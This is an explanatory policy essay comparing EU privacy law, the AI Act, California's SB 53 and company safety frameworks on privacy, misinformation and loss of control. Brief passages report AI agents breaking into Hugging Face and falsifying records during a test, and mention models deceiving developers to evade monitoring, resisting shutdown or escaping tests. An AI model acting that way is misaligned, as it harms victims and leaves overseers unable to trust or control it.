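Anthropic could weaken its pledge to pause because no one outside the company could enforce it. Companies cannot drop a law so easily, but the laws that governments have passed rank the three harms differently. European law covers privacy more broadly than loss of control. The newest American state laws on advanced AI, like most of the companies' own safety frameworks, cover loss of control but not privacy. Enforcement also varies, and some of the broadest rules have rarely led to a penalty that lasted.

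### European privacy law and the case against OpenAI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, protects any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to use this information, even if the person has already published it. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as sensitive. An insurer that inferred from a woman's public posts that she was having chemotherapy would probably be handling health data, which the law protects most strictly. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so it can apply to a chatbot's false claims about a real person, but not to false claims about a war or a vaccine. It has no rules on keeping AI under control.

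Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and failing to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not reported a March 2023 leak that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

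The court held that Italy lost the right to decide the case once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante reached its decision.

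In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that this leaves a gap, because the court never showed that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating because it has no base in the EU. If it opened one a month before the first fine, every pending case could collapse. Their reading does not settle the question, and as of June the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

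The GDPR gives privacy a high priority, but a company launching a chatbot has had little reason to fear the law. PPC Land calls the annulled penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed over the launch of a generative AI product. It also reports that companies have overturned or are contesting nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

### What the AI Act bans and what it postpones

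The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans a few practices. Since February 2025, companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet, or sell systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm. These bans protect privacy and limit manipulation, but none deals with loss of control.

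The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI-made intimate images to the AI Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers material showing the sexual abuse of children.

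A developer breaks this law if it builds a system to make such images, or if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards against them. A user breaks it only by setting out to make such an image.

The second test would probably have covered Grok, which undressed people in response to one-sentence prompts. But the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included people in underwear and swimwear in its estimate of 3 million sexualised images, so many of those images would fall outside the ban.

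National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. Its guidelines for applying the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

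A rule on marking AI output also took full effect the same day. Developers of generative systems that were on the EU market before August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This is the Act's most direct measure against misinformation. The mark can help a social network label a fake picture, but it shows only that AI made the picture, and many AI pictures deceive nobody. The rule also doesn't cover fakes made without AI.

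The revision that introduced the ban on intimate images also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes. These rules cover software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Gebru wants governments to deal with the kind of harm such software can cause. The rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain products that have their own EU safety rules. Developers of the most capable models have had to assess catastrophic risks since August 2025.

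The European Union explained this sequence by saying that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so complying would have cost companies more than expected. People whom a hiring system treats unfairly still have to wait, and critics could cite the sequence as proof that distant dangers come first, although the stated reason does not depend on a fear of extinction.

### The dispute over Europe's Code of Practice

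The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these as risks specific to the models' most advanced capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU, for example through effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

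Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it includes cases where regaining control would not be extremely costly. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. That would cover a chatbot instructed to turn voters against a candidate, but not one that misreports the news by mistake.

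The first draft, from November 2024, also had large-scale discrimination on the main list. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of additional risks, including privacy, that developers could choose to consider. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew from the process in protest at the weak protection of reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing what legislators had agreed.

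There was a reasonable case for the shorter list. A small, old model can leak an email address or rank job applicants unfairly, so these risks are not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Data protection and discrimination law also already apply to them. But the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights, and a bias in one model can spread to thousands of products built on it. The appeal to existing law is also weaker because authorities have not successfully enforced that law against ChatGPT.

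The final Code is a compromise. Developers have to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and discrimination, when they look for further systemic risks, but each developer decides whether such a risk is systemic in its own model. The Code's rules on reporting serious incidents are wider than its main list of risks because they also cover breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office has been able to fine developers under this part of the Act since August 2026.

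### How American laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

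New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows this definition. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two as transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass. The three laws are meant to let outsiders see what developers do about the most dangerous risks, rather than to prevent every kind of harm.

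Privacy violations and misinformation fall outside SB 53's definition unless they lead to deaths or destruction in one of the three listed ways. A model could expose every Californian's medical records, or a persuasive chatbot could swing a presidential election, without meeting the definition. The law also excludes the slow accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh worries about, because the damage has to come from a single incident. Amodei's botnet would count because it would be an unsupervised cyberattack causing far more than $1 billion in damage.

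The July attack on Hugging Face fell well short of a catastrophe under SB 53, but it may have been a reportable incident. Developers must tell the state when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some records during a test of hacking, not of deception. Lawyers could still argue over whether a few crude falsifications showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

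Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A European fine of 3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Under SB 53, a large developer can also be penalised for breaking commitments it chose to put in its published plan, which may matter more than the size of the fines.

Americans rely on other laws for protection from fakes and privacy violations. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The new European ban also covers companies that make the tools used to create such images. More than half of the states have laws on deepfakes in elections, but these can conflict with free speech. In August 2025 a federal judge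 struck down two California election deepfake laws, one on free-speech grounds and the other because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

About 20 US states have general privacy laws. California amended its own in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system. The amendment helps people whose details a model has memorised, but it does not solve the technical problem of removing those details.

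The federal government has mostly chosen voluntary measures for advanced AI. According to TVW, President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine new models before release. The Associated Press reported that the accord he and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and companies that already employ auditors and safety staff gave up little by signing it.

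### What the companies track

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion until April 2025. The revised version tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's reasons follow from the criteria for tracked risks that it adopted at the same time. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Swaying an election, however important, would rarely meet that standard. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its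 investigations of influence operations.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. DeepMind also expanded its treatment of models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct or shut them down. Both companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, so they probably chose differently because they define severe harm differently. Experiments since then have strengthened the case for tracking persuasion, though the finding that its effects fade would support OpenAI's choice.

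Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. It focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that automates research. OpenAI may change its priorities again. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

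None of the three frameworks treats privacy risks as something that could stop a release. The companies cover privacy in their data policies, and they forbid customers from using their models for deception or unlawful surveillance. Those rules mostly restrict customers, while the safety frameworks restrict the company itself. OpenAI can close the account of an Iranian operative who invents reporters, but its 2025 framework doesn't require it to delay a model for being too persuasive.

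| Instrument | Privacy | Misinformation and manipulation | Loss of control | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Broad protection | Only false claims about identifiable people | Not covered | National data protection authorities |
| AI Act's bans | Some practices, including intimate fakes | Harmful manipulation of behaviour | Not covered | National authorities and the AI Office |
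| EU Code of Practice | Developers must consider it but need not treat it as systemic | Harmful manipulation, at scale | Always assessed | AI Office |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above the threshold for deaths or damage | State authorities |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images only | Not covered | Not covered | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Not covered | Removed in April 2025 | Partly, through self-improvement | OpenAI |
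| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Not covered | Harmful manipulation | Covered | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Anthropic |

### Amodei's proposals as policy

The law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would go further than SB 53 but cover a similarly narrow list of risks. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be officials or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would include protection against political favouritism.

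He wants to keep the list short because, in his experience with Anthropic's own policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of compliance effort while bigger risks go unnoticed. This is a good argument for precise rules, but a weaker one for leaving out well-understood harms. The faking of intimate images, for example, is much better documented than loss of control.

Amodei does propose a privacy measure in the same essay. He wants to stop the government from buying bulk data on Americans for surveillance, which would close the gap at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But the measure would not limit what companies such as Anthropic can collect and keep.

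The July attack also exposed a gap in his June proposal. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a test required before release might have come too late. SB 53 only partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state how they assess the risks of using models internally.

The first step of Amodei's September plan is a better answer. Evaluators inside each company would examine the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic would be admitting its evaluators voluntarily. Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other frontier companies, which would bring it closer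 to bank supervision.

The second step, a joint limit on the rate of progress in democratic countries, needs a way to measure progress and an exception from competition law. Officials can count computing power fairly easily, but a better training method can make a model more capable without more computing power. The third step, an agreement with authoritarian states, depends on checking what happens inside data centres in countries that may not admit inspectors. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult and says the steps need not happen in order.

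### Liability, where Gebru and Huang meet

Huang, then the head of Nvidia, rejected new regulation in September and pointed to existing laws on cybersecurity and damage. TimesLIVE reports that he said, "Apply that first," and warned against letting a "doomsday narrative" exempt anyone from those laws. According to Goodman, Gebru says that the companies are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". Although Huang and Gebru disagree about almost everything else, both suspect that talk of catastrophe could help companies escape ordinary responsibility, and both would start with existing laws.

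Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. It suits cases with a known victim, a provable cause and a loss that a court can price. The attack on Hugging Face is a nearly ideal case for liability, because the victim knows who broke in and what the repairs cost.

Liability law deals less well with privacy violations. People whose details have leaked often cannot tell which company leaked them, and each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026, makes developers liable for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data caused by defective software, including AI. But according to its preamble, a privacy infringement or discrimination does not by itself make a developer liable under the directive. Victims of privacy violations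 have to rely on the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress.

The law has even more trouble with misinformation. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. A court in Georgia ruled against him in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. There may be no loss to compensate when nobody believes a false statement, and a false statement about a policy may mislead millions of people without creating a particular victim who could sue.

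Liability does not work for the largest disasters because no company could pay for the damage. A company worth $50 billion that caused $200 billion in damage could pay for a quarter of it at most, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. If humanity went extinct, there would be no court to hear a case. Huang's preference for existing law therefore makes sense for accidents like the one in July, but existing law is not enough for anyone who thinks a permanent loss of control is possible. Huang does not think it is, so his policy is consistent with his forecast.

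### Measures that serve several harms

Officials can act before they settle how to rank the harms, because some measures reduce more than one. The table compares the four most promising measures with two that require harder choices.

| Measure | Privacy | Misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can check what companies store and who can read it | Can test how accurate and persuasive models are | Can examine training and internal use |
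| Incident reports | Reveal leaks | Reveal influence operations | Reveal escapes and deception |
| Liability | Works if a victim can prove the source and the loss | Rarely works | Works for limited damage only |
| Security | Protects stored data | Helps little | Makes theft and escape harder |
| Slowing development | Does little about existing systems | Does little about existing systems | Gives researchers time |
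| Limits on open models | Mixed effects | Make misuse harder | Prevent copies nobody can recall |

Audits can cover the widest range of harms, but only if auditors have instructions to check for more than one. Amodei's evaluators could check whether deleted chats are really gone, but his description of their job doesn't require it. Adding this task would take little work compared with setting up the inspections. However, the evaluators might see users' private conversations, so they would need strict limits on what they could copy or publish.

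Privacy and AI safety have separate rules for reporting incidents. Under the GDPR, companies generally have 72 hours to report a leak of personal data. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. If an AI agent escaped its test and read a stranger's mailbox, the incident could be reportable under the GDPR but not SB 53, so neither regulator would necessarily learn everything that happened. Sending a single form to both would fix that gap. OpenAI promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, according to TimesLIVE, but the company would decide what to leave out of them.

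Fewer people oppose security than any other measure. Locking down OpenAI's internal software store would have hindered the July agents, and similar precautions protect stored conversations from thieves. Security does little about misinformation, because most people who spread falsehoods don't need to steal a model.

### Measures that force a choice

Slowing development would help prevent loss of control if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with the extra time, but it would not remove any faked pictures. It would also use up political effort, because a government would have to change competition law and negotiate with rivals abroad. For critics who put present harms first, this use of political effort is the strongest reason to oppose a slowdown, even if the slowdown itself did no harm.

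Limits on open-weight models can reduce some harms and increase others, and privacy is affected both ways. A developer cannot recall an open model after people have copied it, and users can strip out its safeguards to make intimate fakes or run an influence operation. But someone who runs an open model on her own computer can ask about an illness without sending the question to any company. Restricting such models would push her towards services that store what she types, and give the few companies that run them the kind of power that LeCun and Hooker fear.

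The European Union's ban on intimate images shows that legislators can regulate open models without prohibiting them. The regulation allows open models that can produce such pictures but requires reasonable safeguards and corrections, and it takes into account how the developer released the system. Regulators can expect more from a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it can watch for misuse and block it. The compromise works because the harm is limited to one victim at a time. It would be less acceptable for a model that could help kill thousands of people, since even one failure would be too many.

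Reducing one present harm can also worsen another. To find out whether a hiring system discriminates against an ethnic minority, its developer may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, and privacy law protects that information. The same EU regulation lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data won't do, and they must delete it afterwards. Gebru's side of the debate usually mentions discrimination and loss of privacy together, but here legislators accepted a little less privacy for a better chance of finding discrimination.

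### A different ranking in Africa

Most of these rules come from places where companies build frontier models or sell them to rich customers. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied governments elsewhere, in Africa, and rated how much attention each paid to economic development and to safety. They read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026.

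Every strategy strongly emphasized development, but attention to safety varied. It was high in Nigeria and Morocco, somewhat lower in Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia and South Africa, and low in Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. When governments discussed dangers, they wrote overwhelmingly about disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They all wrote little about the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. The order of priority is therefore almost the reverse of that in SB 53.

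Governments can also define a harm differently. Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism", in which foreign companies take a country's data and keep most of the profit, as a problem. This complaint is as much about fairness between countries as about individual privacy, so a Kenyan who consented to every use of her data could still make it.

The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement. A strategy is also a poor guide to what a government does. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored fairly well on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the study covers the governments most interested in AI.

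Iluobe and Selvan think these governments neglect the longer-term dangers, but the reasons they give make this ranking seem fairly sensible. Disinformation and leaks have identifiable victims, fit laws that officials already know how to apply, and sometimes hurt politicians. A regulator in Nairobi can order a company to stop misusing Kenyan data, but has no power over a training run in California. If officials ranked risks by how much a policy would achieve, a Kenyan could put privacy first and a Californian could put loss of control first, while agreeing about the size of both risks.

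That reasoning holds only while African governments have no influence over frontier developers. Their citizens would suffer in any global catastrophe, yet only one African country belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes, and voluntary accords signed in Washington give the others no role either. If African governments jointly required outside evaluation as a condition of selling AI services across the continent, they would gain some say over a danger they cannot regulate alone.
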